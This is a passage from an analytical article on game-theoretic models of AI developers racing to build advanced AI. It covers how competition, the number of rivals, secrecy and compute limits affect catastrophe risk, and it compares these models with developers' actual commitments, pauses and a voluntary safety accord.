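A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that chance is small) by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Three developers acting as one would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25 points, because one of them wins the prize however long they take.

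| Case | Computing spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three rivals, speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two rivals | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five rivals | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The chance of catastrophe is 75% under the race and 6% under the common rule, and the share of that gap due to the contest depends on which change comes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap. If developers first start counting all the danger they add, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it drops to 44% when Gan assumes that the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe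 instead of 75%.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half their computing into capability, then set κ to whatever value produced that. Discounting and shared hazard explain little of such a fast race, so the contest had to explain the rest. If the race took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would fit. The model also ignores what developers earn from customers during the race, which makes a common rule that nearly halts capability research look cheaper.

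Still, the common rule makes the race almost four times as long, even though it maximises only what the developers stand to gain. It is less clear what society would choose, because people outside the companies would lose far more in a catastrophe but would also wait longer for AI's benefits.

Gan's most surprising result is that the three developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without an agreement if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up everyone. In practice, developers would publish late or withhold some findings, and rivals abroad would read whatever they published.

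### When less computing power makes AI less safe

More rivals make the race riskier in Gan's main case, and a third model gives the same result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

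When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose by building AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm is worth $100 billion, AGI would add $50 billion to the winner, and there is a 40% chance that AGI destroys everything. Winning is worth 0.6 × $150 billion, or $90 billion, which is less than the $100 billion the firm would have if nobody built AGI. But if five others are building it anyway, staying out leaves the firm with an expected value of 0.6 × $100 billion, or $60 billion. Joining gives it a one-in-six chance at the prize, which raises its expected value to $65 billion. Joining is worthwhile unless the firm's entry raises the chance of disaster from 40% to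 more than about 45%.

The same threshold determines whether limiting computing power would make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the threshold, it also makes AGI more dangerous, so a limit would delay AGI and make it safer. Below the threshold, firms use some of the extra resources for safety, and AGI becomes less dangerous. A limit in that case would delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

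Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm in a small industry has 100 units of computing and spends 70 on speed and 30 on safety. If a regulator takes away 20 units and the firm cuts speed by only 5, safety falls by half. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Jones ends the paper on spending by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. By this reasoning, such a tax could make a small industry's own work more dangerous, and the research it funded would have to offset that danger before it improved safety overall.

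Nobody can observe which side of the threshold the industry is on. That depends on how many developers there are, how likely they think a disaster is, and how much they expect to win. With a handful of frontier developers in the United States, the industry could be on either side.

### When danger ends a race

In the models so far, firms choose a plan at the start and don't change it. Real developers watch each other and adjust their speed, which can make restraint possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability stays behind safety. Once capability gets ahead, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

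Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as capability can. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 2.5%. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster when capability is ahead of safety. For simplicity, this risk stays the same however far ahead capability gets.

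| Yearly risk of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Racing only |
| 2.5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing forever |

Below 2.5%, the risk is smaller than the growth two rival developers would give up by slowing together to the pace of safety work. Between 2.5% and 10%, both would prefer to slow together, but neither wants to slow if the other keeps racing. The upper limit is 10% because a leader that slows to the pace of safety work gives up half of its 20% growth. Above 10%, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

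The limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the gain from a firm's own development, β is the loss from its rival's, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of capability development. If safety research advanced at 80% of that top speed, the limits would fall to 1% and 4%. Faster safety research therefore also makes firms more willing to wait for it.

Firms may keep racing even when the risk is high, however. If safety is already far behind, catching up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing. Firms may also underestimate the risk. A firm that thinks it is 1% will race even if the true figure is 15%.

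Pacing also becomes harder when firms can hide their best models. In the middle range, each firm holds back because its rival would respond to cheating by racing. If a new model stays secret until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and if the delay is long enough, the threat of racing no longer deters it. Outside assessors could shorten the delay, but their findings may also help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. To convince rivals that it is pacing, a developer would have to show them some of the information it has a competitive reason to hide.

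Two months earlier, the same economists had examined secrecy and trust in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). They assumed that a firm that stops can never restart, and that developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though possibly later than a firm with no active rival would. In one example, the rivals can go about 80% further, to a point where development is nearly twice as dangerous. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster.

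Distrust also keeps both firms from stopping if each thinks it likely enough that the other never would. Faster news about what the other firm is doing usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

When firms can keep responding to each other, information about their rivals lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but in their model each team makes only one choice, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions.

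### Competition that makes products safer

Companies in some industries compete on safety. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, started crashing new cars and publishing star ratings. Carmakers complained that nobody could earn four stars, but Volvo earned them within months. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it.

Suppose customers in the two-firm example can see which firm is careful and prefer its product, so that a hasty firm beats a careful one only 40% of the time. A hasty firm now earns $28 billion against a careful rival, down from $45 billion, and a careful firm earns $54 billion against a hasty rival, up from $35 billion. Both firms are therefore careful, and if one falls behind on safety, it has to catch up.

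Cars suit this kind of competition because the buyer rides in the car, can look up its rating, and can choose another model next time. Competition worked much less well where the buyer didn't bear the risk. Euro NCAP also tested how badly cars injured pedestrians, but those scores stayed poor for years. The EU eventually made pedestrian tests compulsory for new models.

An AI agent that pays invoices twice harms the customer who bought it, so competition between developers should make agents more reliable. Competition between the businesses that deploy agents can likewise increase what those businesses spend on safety. But competition may do less to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, because most of the people harmed would not be the developer's customers.

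The risk also depends on how long a lead lasts. Carmakers sell alongside each other for decades, and no single car determines which of them survive. AI has looked similar so far, with the best model changing every few months and most customers free to switch. If an early lead mattered only half as much as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe in the three-developer race would be 49% instead of 75%. If it mattered twice as much, the chance would be 81%. AI that improves itself could make leads last much longer, because the developer with the best model would also have the best tool for developing the next one. Competition would then resemble Armstrong and colleagues' race more than the car market.

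### What developers have done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors kept going. OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

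Gan's model supports Kaplan's claim about what a developer would lose by pausing alone. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only a little, from 50% of their computing to 35%. The careful developer's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and by Gan's formulas it loses about a fifth of its expected value, even though everyone is safer. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A company that counted everyone's losses would consider even this smaller reduction well worth having.

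UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each developer would have anyway. The baseline case is exactly at that threshold, so rivals do not react at all to small changes. Anthropic's old commitment provides little evidence of whether rivals would slow down, because the company never had to use it and rivals had no pause to respond to.

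Companies have shown more interest in slowing down together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September Amodei called for developers to pace frontier development so that safety research and institutions had time to catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

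These statements fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's first model, where everybody would prefer to pace but nobody wants to do it alone. Bueno de Mesquita also argues that a company can want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they would reduce the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. That makes the calls for regulation more believable, but the critics could still be right, since a rule can make AI safer and also keep new companies out. A company also gives up very little by supporting an agreement that does not yet exist.

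Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has opposed a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so a developer that considers itself behind has reason to object to a pause. Zuckerberg may also think the danger is smaller than Amodei does. We can't use the models to tell these explanations apart, because all firms in them have the same view of the risk. Either way, pacing is much harder to sustain when other developers expect a large one to keep going.

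Meta signed September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, the accord calls for each company to have four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. It is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

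Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The accord could make the race safer if audits led developers to do more safety work. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if developers didn't respond by putting all their remaining computing into capability. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

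Some of developers' decisions don't fit a pure race. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, although no rival had promised to wait. Fear of losing customers can explain shelving the model. The pause in training could mean that OpenAI thought the danger was high enough to slow down alone, unless it mainly feared the government's reaction. A leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slows down alone when the risk is above the upper limit. Both delays lasted weeks or months, much less than the four extra years that Gan's common rule would take.

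A lasting agreement would also have to be legal. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance lets competitors work together on standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but agreements to restrict output are usually illegal, and a joint limit on research could look like one. Gan would treat limits on research separately from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them from antitrust law would be harmless. Without an exemption, developers that agreed to slow down together would risk being sued.
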